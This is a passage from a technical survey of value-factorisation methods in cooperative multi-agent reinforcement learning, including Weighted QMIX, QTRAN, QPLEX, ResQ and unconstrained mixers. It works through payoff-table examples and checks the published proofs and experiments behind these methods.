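A monotonic mixing network can give any joint action the highest value, so a team that has settled on a poor joint action can improve without a more flexible network. The fit has to be accurate where accuracy affects the agents' choices, with its errors elsewhere. If training counted only the best joint action, QMIX would fit that payoff exactly, but nothing would push the values of the other joint actions below it. The remedies in this section try to fit the best joint action accurately while still keeping the other values below it.

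### Counting bad joint actions for less

Rashid and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, Weighted QMIX. It keeps QMIX's monotonic mixing and multiplies each squared error by a weight w:

minimise Σ w(a) ( Q(a) − q(a) )²

The *central weighting* gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and every other joint action a smaller weight α. The *optimistic weighting* gives a weight of 1 to every joint action whose fitted value is currently too low, because any of these might be the best one, and α to the rest.

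Under the central weighting, lowering α either helps or has no effect. A fit that ranks the best joint action first has no error on that action, so its whole error shrinks in proportion to α. Other fits usually have some error on the best joint action, which doesn't shrink. In the 8/−12/0 game, the fit that ranks A first has an error of 288α, and the one that ranks A last has 1600α/(1 + 4α). With α = 0.1, these errors are 28.8 and 114.3. In the variant (8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5), lowering α changes which fit is best. With equal weights, the best fit has both agents choose C for a payoff of 5. With α = 0.1, that fit has an error of 114.9, while the fit that ranks A first has an error of 41.0, so both agents choose A.

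The central weighting depends on the best joint action, which the team is still trying to find, so the working algorithm uses a guess. It trains a second value network without the monotonicity constraint. A step gets full weight if its target exceeds that network's value for the team's current greedy joint action, or if the step used the greedy joint action. The second network also supplies the next-state values in the targets, but the agents never use it to act.

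### How small α has to be

Rashid and colleagues prove, for each weighting, that some α above zero makes the fit rank the best joint action first. The proof compares two errors. If the best joint action comes first, the error is at most α times the largest possible squared error, summed over all joint actions. If it doesn't, the proof argues, the fit undervalues the best joint action by at least Δ, the gap between the best and second-best payoffs, so the error is at least Δ². The first is smaller than the second when

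α < Δ² (1 − γ)² / ( R² · kⁿ )

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards and kⁿ is the number of joint actions. In a one-step game γ is 0. For the 8/−12/0 game the bound is 64/(400 × 9), or about 0.018.

The bound is proportional to the square of the gap and shrinks as the number of joint actions grows, so no single α satisfies it for every table. In a long task with γ = 0.99 and eight agents who have six actions each, the bound is below one in ten billion. Rashid and colleagues tried α = 0.1 and 0.5 for their hunting task and used 0.1. On the StarCraft maps they tried values down to 0.01 and settled on 0.5 and 0.75. These values are far above the bound, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't explain why Weighted QMIX worked on those maps.

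This bound is usually much stricter than necessary. The table compares it with the value the exact central weighting requires when all joint actions are equally common.

| Payoffs, two agents | Bound in the proof | α that ranks the best joint action first |
|---|---|---|
| 8/−12/0 game | 0.018 | any, including 1 |
| Ten actions each, prize 5, penalty 12, otherwise 0 | 0.0009 | below about 0.025 |
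| (4, 0; 3, 3) | 0.016 | none |

In the second game, α = 0.1 is too large. The fit that ranks A first for both agents has an error of 212, while one that ranks A first for agent 1 and last for agent 2 has an error of 151. With the lower-error fit, agent 1 would play A, agent 2 would play something else, and they would receive the penalty.

### The weights multiply the data

The fit depends on both the weight given to a joint action and how often that action occurs in the buffer, because the two are multiplied. The weighting therefore doesn't free the fit from the behaviour policy, contrary to what Rashid and colleagues write.

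In the 8/−12/0 game with ε = 0.1, a team that favours B makes 58 lone attempts at A for every joint one. A weight of α = 0.1 reduces the 58 to an effective 5.8, which still outweighs the single success. Under both weightings, the fit that ranks A last has an error per play of 0.38, against about 0.9 for the fit that ranks A first, so the team stays at B. It would leave B only if α were below about 0.013. Weighted QMIX therefore depends on finding the reward for joint A while ε is still high, as ordinary QMIX does, though it has more time to do so.

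*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem in words. When agents explore separately, most of the data come from joint actions in which a single agent deviates from the current joint action. The weights discount the bad results among them, so the team's current choice looks better than it should. The paper gives this as one of three reasons why Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX on some StarCraft maps. It also says that giving samples a low weight wastes them, and that the second network barely distinguishes one joint action from another because the agents' actions are a small part of its input. Replacing that network and making the agents explore together narrowed the gap on the map the paper tested.

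Random rewards cause a further problem because the theorems define the weights by expected payoffs, while the algorithm computes them from single results. Suppose an action gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. With α = 0.1, the optimistic weighting gives each 14 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of 0.1. The fitted value settles at 12.7 instead of the expected reward of 7, the same value the hysteretic learner reached with the same ratio. The unrestricted network weights all its errors equally and so avoids this bias, but the agents choose actions by the utilities, which are fitted with the biased weights.

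### A tie that defeats every α

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* claims that on some payoff tables the best joint action is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX for any α. This claim is correct, although it contradicts the theorems, and it can be checked by hand on the table (4, 0; 3, 3). In this table, agent 1 is certain to get 3 by choosing B, or can get 4 by choosing A if agent 2 also chooses A.

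1. Suppose agent 1 ranks A first. In the second column, A pays 0 and B pays 3, so the fit must average them. With equal data, the central weighting gives an error of 4.5α.
2. Suppose agent 1 ranks B first. The second column now fits exactly. In the first column the payoffs are 4 and 3, and the fit gives both cells the same value, close to 4. The error is α/(1 + α).
3. The second error is smaller for every α above zero. Agent 1 chooses B and the team gets 3.

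Reducing α doesn't help, because the fit that selects the inferior joint action also has almost no error on the best one. It raises the inferior action's value to match the best one's, and the agents' utilities rank the inferior action first. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that any other joint action the agents choose must have a strictly higher fitted value than the best one. When the two values tie, the gap Δ drops out of the argument. The optimistic weighting fails on the same table, with errors of 9α/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α). The claim that Weighted QMIX converges to the best policy depends on these theorems, so it doesn't hold in general either.

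On this table, the failure is a minor concern for someone using the method. With ε = 0.1, agent 2 plays A nearly all the time, so A is clearly better for agent 1 and the fit ranks it first. The failure occurs only with exploratory data, and it lasts longer where no agent can improve the payoff by changing its action alone.

In *POWQMIX*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a table of that sort, (8, −12, −12; −12, 0, 0; −12, 0, 7.9), on fully random play. The network trained with the central weighting found the payoff of 8, and the one trained with the optimistic weighting ended at 7.9. The second network's fitted values lay between 9.6 and 16.8, above every payoff in the table, which suggests that overestimates had little effect on the fit. The exact optimistic fit never ranks A first for both agents on this table. For very small α, that ranking has an error of about 1,080α, and letting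 one agent rank C first lowers it to about 832α, again through a tie.

### Choosing the weights differently

POWQMIX keeps a monotonic joint value and tries to identify more accurately which joint actions should get full weight. A separate network, which can represent any joint value that satisfies IGM, takes the agents' utilities as given and learns only how to scale them. The joint actions to which it assigns as high a value as the current greedy one form a set of candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that this set always contains the best joint action and eventually contains only that action. The second part of the proof assumes α = 0 and a joint value with a single highest entry, so it does not cover ties.

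With a weight of zero, nothing pulled down POWQMIX's estimates of the −12 payoffs in the table above. It ranked A first, but its nine fitted values all lay between 7.90 and 8.00, and the best joint action led the next by about 0.02. Rashid and colleagues kept α above zero for this reason. Even so, in the hunting task, Huang and colleagues found that only POWQMIX consistently learned the best policy at all three punishments they tried.

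Mei, Zhou and Lan (2023), in *ReMIX*, derive the weights by minimising an upper bound on the team's *regret*, the return it loses by not following the best policy. An overestimated joint action gets a weight of almost zero. The weight of an underestimated one grows with the size of the error and with how typical the step is of the team's current behaviour, and also depends on the slope of the mixing network. This recovers the optimistic weighting as a special case, with a variable weight in place of the constant 1. But minimising an upper bound on regret doesn't guarantee the smallest regret, and because overestimates get almost no weight, training barely lowers them, as in POWQMIX.

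### Fitting in several rounds

All these weightings are meant to find the best joint action in one fit. Wan and colleagues had earlier tried to make the best joint action the only point where training could settle, but their method has to approximate which one is best. The multi-round method in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* only requires each fit to find a better joint action than the last one did.

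It works on the table (8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5) as follows:

1. Fit the payoffs as they are. Both agents choose C, for a payoff of 5.
2. Subtract 5 from every payoff and replace anything negative with 0. Only one positive entry remains, giving (3, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0). This table is monotonic, so QMIX can fit it exactly, and both agents choose A, for a payoff of 8.
3. Subtract 8 and clip again. Every entry is now 0, and the agents could choose anything.
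4. The payoff did not rise in step 3, so stop and play the joint action from step 2.

Clipping removes both obstacles to reaching the highest payoff. The penalties around A become zeros, so they no longer lower the values of its row and column, and the safe joint actions no longer look better by comparison. In the 8/−12/0 game, a team stuck at 0 would face the payoff matrix (8, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) in the next round.

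The theory builds on the result that a joint action with the lowest payoff is never stable when exploration is rare and the whole team deviates together. After clipping, every joint action no better than the previous choice has the lowest payoff, 0. If each round ends on a joint action with a positive clipped payoff, the original payoff rises each round, and the team must reach the best joint action because there are finitely many.

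Showing that the learner cannot settle on a bad joint action does not show that it settles on a good one. An ideal learner, though probably not a real one, can switch back and forth between two mismatched joint actions, as in the 8/−12/0 game. This can happen on the clipped table (1, 0; 0, 1), for example. The stopping rule then prevents harm, since the team keeps the previous round's joint action, but the round brings no improvement.

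In the paper's risk-reward games, the method always found the best joint action with three agents and five actions. With five agents and five actions it succeeded with high probability, and with eight actions it struggled, though it still did better than the other methods. A version that repeated the rounds without the subtraction and clipping did worse on these games and on the hunting task, so the clipping matters as well as the extra rounds.

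Three rounds were usually enough. In the hunting task, the second round supplied the final choice in about 30 per cent of cases with no punishment and nearly 50 per cent with a large punishment. The third supplied it in about 5 per cent. The guarantee may hold only after many more rounds, because each round only has to find *some* improvement, and a table with many matching sets of actions could take one round for each set.

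The method has several costs:

- Each round needs its own pass through the networks, so the computation grows with the number of rounds.
- The targets come from an unrestricted value network, so its errors pass into every fit. They also arrive later than ordinary targets, and the win rate on one StarCraft map rose slowly as a result.
- In every round after the first, each agent's network takes the whole team's previous choice as input. The agents must therefore exchange their choices several times before they act once.

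The last of these is the most serious, because the constraint was accepted so that agents could act separately. The stopping rule makes it worse, because the team has to consult the unrestricted network during execution to decide whether a round has improved the payoff. On most of the StarCraft maps, that network also took the true state as input. The paper acknowledges that its method can be read as a form of communication. A team of robots could use it only with a fast shared channel.

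### Getting better data instead

Another group of remedies leaves the fit unchanged and changes the data used for training. Zhang and colleagues train an additional optimistic network and draw exploratory actions according to its estimates instead of uniformly. If that network has identified A as the best action in the 8/−12/0 game, an agent that favours B tries A with probability ε instead of ε/3. On a 50,000-step schedule, ideal optimistic draws would keep A common enough for the exact fit to rank it highest for about 36,000 steps, instead of about 2,800. Like other optimistic learners, the method can overvalue an action that earned a high reward by chance.

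UneVEn, which Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets its coordinated data from other tasks. The team learns a set of related tasks at the same time, each giving different weights to the parts of the reward. It uses *successor features*, which predict how much of each part of the reward a policy will collect, to compute the policy's value under any set of weights. Policies from related tasks that the team has already solved then help it explore the target task. For the crate, a related task might have no penalty for dropping it, so the team would quickly learn to lift together.

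A small amount of such data can lead an independent learner to prefer A, because both agents choose A in the same play. Suppose the two agents favour B with ε = 0.1 and a fraction of the plays comes from the team that always lifts. An independent learner's average for A overtakes its average for B once that fraction exceeds about 4 per cent. If the two agents chose A independently of each other, each would need to choose it more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

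CURO, a curriculum method from 2022, trains the team on a sequence of easier tasks before the target task. It creates these by altering the target task's reward function to suit the team's current ability, then transfers both the learned values and the stored experience. In the 8/−12/0 game, a designer could begin with a penalty of 4. Against a random partner, A then averages 0 and B averages −1.33, so agents learn to choose A without another remedy. When the penalty returns to 12, both agents already favour A, and even an averaging learner keeps choosing it as long as ε stays below about 0.94.

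Neither method alters what QMIX can represent. They set the team's starting point, and low exploration then preserves it. Both require knowing which part of the reward to soften, which is easy when the task has an explicit penalty for failed coordination and harder when the loss comes from a battle that goes badly thirty steps later. A softened task can also have a different best joint action from the original, in which case the team starts from the wrong place.

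### Exploring by softmax

*ME-IGM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with *maximum-entropy* learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for earning a return. Each agent chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their scores, so it tries an almost-best action often and a terrible one rarely.

If a separate network learns the action probabilities, an agent's most likely action may not be the one with its highest utility, and the team loses the agreement that IGM provides. Chen and colleagues fix this with an *order-preserving transformation*, a small network with non-negative weights that turns each agent's utilities into the scores that set its probabilities. Because the weights are non-negative, the transformation keeps the actions in the same order, and the one with the highest utility remains the most likely. Training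 adjusts the transformation so that the agents' scores sum to approximately the joint value, which makes the team explore roughly in line with that value. After training, each agent takes its highest-utility action and no longer needs the true state.

On the 8/−12/0 game, both agents in the version built on QMIX learned to play A with probability 1. Ordinary QMIX learned −8.5 for the five joint actions involving A and 0.2 for the others, and ended with a payoff of 0. FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method with a more flexible joint value, fitted all nine payoffs exactly but gave A a probability of only 0.21, so it mostly chose the wrong actions.

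The table that the successful method learned is odd:

(8, −12, −14; −8, −28, −30; −10, −30, −32)

The true payoff for both agents choosing B is 0, but the network estimates −28. Its total squared error over the nine cells is 3,632, compared with 288 for the best monotonic fit. Each of the network's values is exactly a sum of one number per agent, so VDN could represent them too. The agents had stopped playing the joint actions without A, so errors there barely affected the fit. The success therefore came from the data, not from QMIX's ability to represent more than VDN can.

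It is less clear whether softmax exploration would find the prize reliably. Chen and colleagues show one learned table per method, on a single game, and their theorem bounds how much a policy update can lower the joint value but does not cover whether the team reaches the best joint action. Softmax exploration reinforces whichever action is slightly ahead. In this game, random play falls just short of the level at which A gets the better average, so a little luck early on would be enough to tip the team towards A. With a penalty of 30, the same mechanism could just as easily settle the team on B.

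On SMACv2, the QMIX version beat ordinary QMIX on all 15 scenarios, by about seven percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues took the ordinary QMIX scores for this comparison from another paper. In their own comparison on three scenarios, the gain ranged from 2 to 7 points, with standard deviations of 4 to 5. Extending ordinary QMIX's epsilon-greedy exploration did not close the gap on the one scenario they tried. SMACv2's payoffs are close to monotonic, so the constraint causes few problems there, and the softmax draws probably helped by improving exploration in general.

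## Remedies that widen or remove the constraint

Monotonic joint value functions are only some of those that satisfy IGM. QTRAN, QPLEX and ResQ try to cover the rest, so that agents can still act separately on payoffs such as the 8/−12/0 game. Other methods soften or drop the monotonicity constraint, and lose its guarantee of IGM. With any of these methods, being able to represent the payoffs does not ensure that training finds the best joint action. Ye and colleagues proved that a method able to represent every payoff table can still get stuck at any joint action.

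### QTRAN: a sum that lies above the payoffs

Son and colleagues do not force the agents' utilities to reproduce the payoffs. QTRAN trains three estimators together: the utilities, an unrestricted joint value Q(a), and a correction V that depends on the agents' histories but not on their actions. It then asks for two things:

- At the joint action made up of the agents' favourites, the sum of the utilities plus V equals Q.
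- At every other joint action, the sum plus V is at least as large as Q.

If both conditions hold, no joint action has a higher joint value than the favourites. The value of any joint action is at most its sum plus V, the favourites have the largest sum, and their value equals that sum plus V.

In the 8/−12/0 game, suppose V = 0 and each agent has a utility of 4 for A and 0 for B and C. The sums are (8, 4, 4; 4, 0, 0; 4, 0, 0), which equal the payoff of 8 and are at or above all the other payoffs. The 4s exceed the true payoffs of −12 by 16, but this doesn't matter because the unrestricted Q stores the true payoffs and the sums only have to rank the actions.

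Training adds a squared error for each of the two conditions to the ordinary Q-learning error for Q. The second error counts only when the sum plus V is too low. A penalty of −12 therefore doesn't pull down the utility of A once the sum for that joint action exceeds −12, whereas in QMIX every lone attempt at A pulls the estimate down.

Suppose both agents favour B. After the correction, the first condition requires the summed utilities to equal 0 when both choose B, and the second requires them to be at least 8 when both choose A. Both conditions can't hold while B has the higher utility, so an error remains, and reducing it raises A's utility and lowers B's. This depends on data in which both agents choose A, which are rare once exploration is low. QTRAN found the best joint action in this game under random play.

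The guarantee requires both conditions to hold exactly, but training only penalises violations. It also requires an accurate Q, but to handle many agents, Son and colleagues build that network from a sum of the agents' hidden features, which they acknowledge reduces its expressive power. The conditions are sensitive to the scale of the utilities. If each agent's utility is 100 for A and 0 for the other actions, both agents choose A, but the second condition fails. V must then be −192, so when only one agent chooses A, the utilities plus V sum to −92, well below the payoff of −12. Shrinking the utilities fixes this without changing either agent's choice, but the network has to learn a suitable scale.

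QTRAN has done badly on longer tasks. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it was among the worst methods on five StarCraft maps and among the best on one.

### QPLEX and its simplification

*QPLEX* (2020) builds IGM into the network instead of penalising violations, and its theory shows that the design covers every joint value that satisfies IGM. It works with *advantages*. An agent's advantage for an action is the action's utility minus the agent's highest utility, so it is zero for the favourite and negative for everything else. The joint value is

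Q_tot(a) = V₁ + … + Vₙ + λ₁(a) A₁(a₁) + … + λₙ(a) Aₙ(aₙ)

where Vᵢ is agent i's highest utility, Aᵢ is its advantage, and the weights λᵢ are positive. Each weight may depend on the whole joint action, so the same switch by agent 1 can cost the team a lot beside one partner action and little beside another. The weighted terms can't be positive, and they all vanish only when every agent plays a favourite.

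Suppose each agent in the 8/−12/0 game has a utility of 4 for A and 0 for the other two actions. V₁ + V₂ is then 8, the payoff when both play A. When only one agent plays A, the other has an advantage of −4, and a weight of 5 gives 8 − 20 = −12. When neither plays A, both have an advantage of −4, and weights of 1 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. In the experiment in *QPLEX*, the trained network's values were within 0.2 of all nine payoffs. QMIX's value for both agents choosing A was −8.0, which repeats the result of Son and colleagues.

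*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that much of QPLEX's machinery is unnecessary. (The full network also rescales each agent's utilities with further weights and biases.) The same class of joint values needs only one positive weight per joint action:

Q_tot(a) = w(a) · f(A₁, …, Aₙ) + b

Here b is any number that does not depend on the actions, and f is any function of the advantages, such as their sum, that is zero when they are all zero and negative otherwise. With b = 8, advantages of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, and weights of 20 and 4, the formula reproduces the 8/−12/0 game.

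The paper also corrects an error in QPLEX's theory. QPLEX states IGM as conditions on advantages, but those conditions allow a case that violates IGM. In the matching game (1, 0; 0, 1), if both agents are indifferent between A and B, all individual advantages are zero and the conditions hold, but the agents may mismatch and earn 0. The correct requirement is that the joint advantage is zero exactly when all the individual ones are. QPLEX's network meets this requirement anyway, so only the written conditions are wrong.

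This formula leads to QFIX, a family of methods that multiply the joint-action advantage from VDN or QMIX by a learned positive weight. The version used in the experiments adds the correction to the original method's value and doesn't pass gradients through the advantages in the correction. Blocking these gradients helps performance, for reasons the paper says are not fully understood.

On nine SMACv2 scenarios, with five runs each, the corrected versions of VDN and QMIX did better than the originals overall and at least slightly better than QPLEX, which was unstable on two scenarios. For five Protoss units, corrected VDN's mixing network has about 20,000 parameters, compared with 38,000 for QMIX and 135,000 for QPLEX. In Overcooked, where two agents cook meals in a shared kitchen, corrected QMIX did best on three difficult layouts.

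These experiments don't show whether QFIX avoids the failures discussed here, since SMACv2 payoffs are close to monotonic and the paper reports no small payoff tables. In some runs, an extra loss meant to aid training keeps the correction small for about the first 5 per cent of training, so the team at first learns much as it would with VDN or QMIX. That could hinder QFIX in the 8/−12/0 game, where such learning favours the safe actions.

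### Complete classes still have traps

Suppose QPLEX trains on random play of the 8/−12/0 game and both agents currently favour B. No joint value can then exceed the value of both choosing B. The network can fit seven payoffs exactly, but it must compromise on the other two by assigning a value of 4 to both agents choosing A (payoff 8) and to both choosing B (payoff 0). The squared error is 16 + 16 = 32.

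A network that ranked A first would have no error. To reach that ranking, one agent's utility for A must first equal its utility for B, the action it currently ranks first. When the two are equal and the partner plays B, its own top-ranked action, the formula gives the team the same value whether the agent plays A or B. The actual payoffs are −12 and 0, so the error is at least 72. A learner that only reduces its error therefore can't switch to ranking A first once its error has dropped below 72.

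QPLEX can also get trapped on a table that QMIX fits exactly. Take (0, 1; 1, 8), with all four joint actions equally common, and suppose both agents favour A, although choosing it together pays 0. The best fit under that ranking assigns a value of 4 both to the agents choosing A together and to their choosing B together, again with an error of 32. The error must rise to 38 before one agent becomes indifferent between A and B. QMIX avoids this trap because its constraint doesn't allow an agent's switch to B to lower the joint value beside one partner action and raise it beside another. QPLEX's freedom to do this lets it represent more payoffs, but also lets it partly fit the payoff of 8 while both agents still favour A.

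*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* reports the same pattern on two tables. On the first, QPLEX has three stable points, only one of which is the best joint action. On the second, QPLEX has two inferior stable points, although QMIX easily finds the optimum. The analysis assumes random play and lets QPLEX's weights fall to zero. In practice the weights stay slightly positive, which leaves a small push towards the better action, so a trained network may sometimes leave an inferior stable point. The run that learned all nine payoffs correctly shows that QPLEX does not always end up at one.

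The same barriers apply to QFIX. In its formula, the joint value is b whenever every agent plays a favourite action. If one agent has two favourites, the joint value must therefore be the same for either one when the other agents play theirs.

### ResQ: a mask on the current choice

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *ResQ*, split the joint value into two parts:

Q_tot(a) = Q_mon(a) + m(a) · Q_r(a)

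Q_mon is a monotonic function of the utilities, as in QMIX, and the agents use it to choose their actions. Q_r is a residual that can't be positive. The mask m is 0 at the team's current greedy joint action and 1 everywhere else, so Q_mon alone must match the payoff at the greedy joint action. Elsewhere Q_mon only has to be at or above the payoff, and the residual makes up the difference. These conditions are close to QTRAN's, with a monotonic function in place of the sum of utilities.

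ResQ has no inferior stable points. Suppose the greedy joint action is inferior and the fit is exact. Because the action is greedy, its monotonic value is the highest in the table, and the mask makes that value equal to its payoff. But the best joint action has a higher payoff, and its monotonic value must be at least that payoff, which is a contradiction. An exact fit always exists, so a learner that finds one will move on from every inferior action.

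The weakness is that the best joint action is always only weakly stable, as *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* proves. Its example uses the payoffs (8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5), with both agents currently choosing A. One exact solution sets the monotonic part to 9 where agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays C, and to 8 everywhere else. A residual of −9 in that one cell brings the total to the correct payoff of 0. The fit is exact, but the agents now prefer this joint action to the best one, which pays 8.

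Once the agents switch actions, the mask moves with them and the 9 no longer matches the payoff, so the error jumps from zero and training resumes. An ideal learner can therefore find the best joint action, lose it and find it again. The proof shows only that nothing keeps the team at that action. Gradient descent that has reached a good exact fit has no error pushing it to a bad one, so training need not drive the team away. ResQ's returns fluctuated strongly in the hunting task, which fits this account, but the experiment didn't test the cause separately.

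Shen and colleagues say ResQ can find the best joint policy for any joint value function. Under the stability result, however, the best policy is always among the solutions, but training may not settle on it.

### Penalising negative slopes

*Relaxed Monotonic QMIX (R-QMIX)* (2026) keeps QMIX's mixing network but removes the absolute values that keep its weights non-negative. In their place it adds a penalty to the loss. For each agent and each step in the training batch, it computes the slope g of the joint value with respect to the agent's utility and adds

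max(0, η − g)²

multiplied by a strength that can change during training. The margin η is 0.01, so the penalty discourages flat regions as well as negative slopes. The network can still have a negative slope where this reduces the error in the values by more than the penalty costs.

The experiments used four StarCraft maps with six runs each. On 3m, an easy map, QMIX and R-QMIX both won about 98 per cent of battles late in training. The table gives average win rates in per cent on the other three maps over the last quarter of training. MMM2 has a mixed team of infantry and medical aircraft.

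| Map | QMIX | R-QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 42.3 | 97.1 | 24.7 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.0 | 57.5 | about 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 58.0 | 96.6 | 35.2 |

Without the penalty, the same network had a win rate of 21.6 per cent on 27m_vs_30m, far below QMIX's, so the gain did not come from simply allowing negative weights. It may come more from easier optimisation than from representing payoffs that QMIX can't, since evidence suggests that SMAC's payoffs are close to monotonic.

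The QMIX baseline was also weak. Hu and colleagues had reached 84 per cent on 6h_vs_8z by tuning ordinary QMIX, which was more than R-QMIX achieved, although the two studies may have used different versions of the game. QTRAN ran with its default settings.

The penalty measures slopes only at the utilities that occur in the data, and a function can rise at each of those points and still fall between them. With enough hidden units, a mixing network could fit the 8/−12/0 game exactly, have a slope above 0.01 at all nine joint actions, and still give B a higher utility than A. A penalty of zero therefore doesn't guarantee IGM. The paper acknowledges that IGM may fail, and it leaves directly testing how often the agents' own choices differ from the joint action with the highest learned value to future work.

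### No constraint at all: Games A and B

*Beyond Monotonicity* drops the constraint without a penalty, and argues that near-greedy exploration is enough to bring the agents' choices into line with the joint value. Its first test used two one-step games, with agents that explored by epsilon-greedy. Game A is the 8/−12/0 game with the prize raised to 12. Game B is

(12, 0, 10; 0, 0, 10; 10, 10, 10)

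where C guarantees the team 10 and both choosing A pays 12. Since each game has one step, the learning target is just the payoff, and only the mixing network and the exploration matter. The table compares the values that three methods learned. QTRAN, the fourth method in the test, also fitted both games and ranked A first.

| Game and joint action | Payoff | QMIX | QPLEX | Unconstrained mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
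| A: both choose A | 12 | −12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| A: exactly one chooses A | −12 | −12.0 | −17.8 to −14.6 | −12.0 |
| A: neither chooses A | 0 | −0.1 to 0.0 | −44.9 to −44.0 | 0.0 |
| *Payoff the agents get* | | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B: both choose A | 12 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| B: one chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0.1 | 5.3 and 6.9 | 0.0 |
| B: both choose B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B: exactly one chooses C | 10 | 4.1 to 5.6 | −436.0 to −347.0 | 10.0 |
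| B: both choose C | 10 | 10.0 | −789.9 | 10.0 |
| *Payoff the agents get* | | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The unconstrained mixer matched all 18 payoffs, and its agents chose A in both games. QPLEX misjudged many payoffs, some by hundreds, but its agents also ranked A first in both games and earned the maximum. The paper counts QPLEX as a failure along with QMIX and attributes this to monotonic constraints, but QPLEX can represent both tables, so limited representation cannot explain its errors. Its learned values all lie within 0.5 of a sum of one number per agent, so it hardly used its extra capacity. As with the softmax method of Chen and colleagues, the agents probably settled on A early and then produced almost no data about the other joint actions.

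In Game B, QMIX's choice follows from the constraint. When all joint actions are equally common, the best monotonic table that ranks C first has a squared error of 3, while any monotonic table that ranks A first for both agents has a squared error of at least 100. In Game A, QMIX's choice does not follow from the constraint, because the exact monotonic fit under random play ranks A first.

In some ways, A is also easier to learn in these two games than in the 8/−12/0 game. In Game A, the three actions have equal average payoffs under random play, so early learning doesn't favor the other actions over A. In Game B, a team playing C can switch to A one agent at a time, because the payoff stays at 10 when agent 1 switches and rises to 12 when agent 2 follows. It would be useful to know whether the unconstrained mixer also finds A in Game A when the prize is 8 or less.

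### Football, StarCraft and an ablation

For longer tasks, *Beyond Monotonicity* combines the unconstrained mixer with a different learning target, described below, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus is based on random network distillation, in which one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error serves as the bonus and is large in states the second network has rarely seen.

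The full method clearly outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps (3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z) and on three drills in Google Research Football, a simulated football game (three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, an easy counterattack, and a hard counterattack). Each result averages five runs. The method had no advantage on two other StarCraft maps. On 5m_vs_6m it learned more slowly than QMIX before catching up, and on MMM2 it learned slightly more slowly than methods that did equally well in the end.

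Removing the constraint without adding the better targets or the exploration bonus did very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. This agrees with the R-QMIX ablation and with what Hu and colleagues found when they removed the constraint from their own method. Giving the additions to ordinary QMIX didn't consistently help it, and the exploration bonus tended to slow it down. So the gains required both removing the constraint and using at least one of the additions. None of the reported ablations gives the unconstrained mixer just one addition, so it is unclear whether the better targets or the extra exploration produced the gains.

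The size of the gain over QMIX is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on how well QMIX was tuned. Hu and colleagues had shown how much tuning alone can help QMIX on such maps.

### A stability theorem that does not hold

The paper explains its results with a theorem about *zero-loss points*, settings of the utilities at which the mixer reproduces every payoff exactly. Without the constraint, the agents prefer the wrong actions at some of these points. In Game A, suppose each agent's utility is 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. An unconstrained mixing function can output 12 when both utilities are 0, −12 when exactly one is 0, and 0 otherwise. All nine payoffs are then exact, yet both agents choose B and get 0.

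The paper's first theorem states, correctly, that such points exist under random play. Its third theorem claims that near-greedy play makes them unstable. The setting replaces epsilon-greedy choice with a softmax at a low temperature τ and studies the loss

L = Σ μ(a) ( y(a) − Q_tot(a) )²

where y(a) is the payoff and μ(a) is the probability of joint action a, which depends on the utilities. The theorem says that at a zero-loss point with the wrong preferences, the loss has negative curvature in some direction, approximately −(2/τ) times the gap between the best payoff and the one the agents get. The point would then be a *saddle*, from which a small push leads downhill.

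This can't be right, because L is a sum of squares with non-negative weights and is never negative. Any zero-loss point is therefore a global minimum, and no direction leads downhill from it. In Game A, the theorem's formula gives a curvature of −24/τ at the point above, which would make the loss negative nearby.

A direct calculation shows what the curvature is. Each squared error is zero at the point, so every term involving a change in μ drops out. In a direction v, what remains is

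2 Σ μ(a) ( ∇Q_tot(a) · v )²

which is never negative. It takes the same form whether or not the agents' preferences are right. The second theorem, that zero-loss points with the right preferences are stable, rests on positive curvature of this kind, and the bad points have it too.

An earlier step of the proof is also wrong. It assumes that the payoff rises when one agent switches to its part of the best joint action. In Game A, when both agents favour B, one agent's switch to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. Substituting this change into the proof's expression for the curvature makes the sign positive, which would make the bad point stable.

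The model also differs from ordinary training because its gradient includes a term for how the utilities change the exploration probabilities. It can therefore reduce its loss by steering the agents away from joint actions it fits badly, whereas Q-learning only adjusts the values to fit the data it has. In either case, an exact fit leaves no error to learn from, whichever actions the agents try.

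The experimental results stand, but the theorem no longer supports the paper's explanation that the slow start and late surge on the football tasks come from escaping saddle points. The outcome may be decided earlier in training, before the mixer fits the payoffs, when each error still changes the utilities and the utilities still change the data. Wang and colleagues found that training on data from the current policy, or allowing a richer class of joint values, can improve the convergence of value factorisation, and the unconstrained mixer with near-greedy play does something like both. It remains unclear why its utilities end up ranking A first when the reverse ranking would give the same loss.

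### What the team loses without IGM

Without IGM, QMIX's shortcut of mixing each agent's highest utility gives the value of the agents' greedy joint action, which may be lower than the maximum. At the bad zero-loss point in Game A, it gives 0, although the table contains a 12. An earlier step that leads to this state then gets a target of 0 instead of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Finding the true maximum requires checking all kⁿ joint actions.

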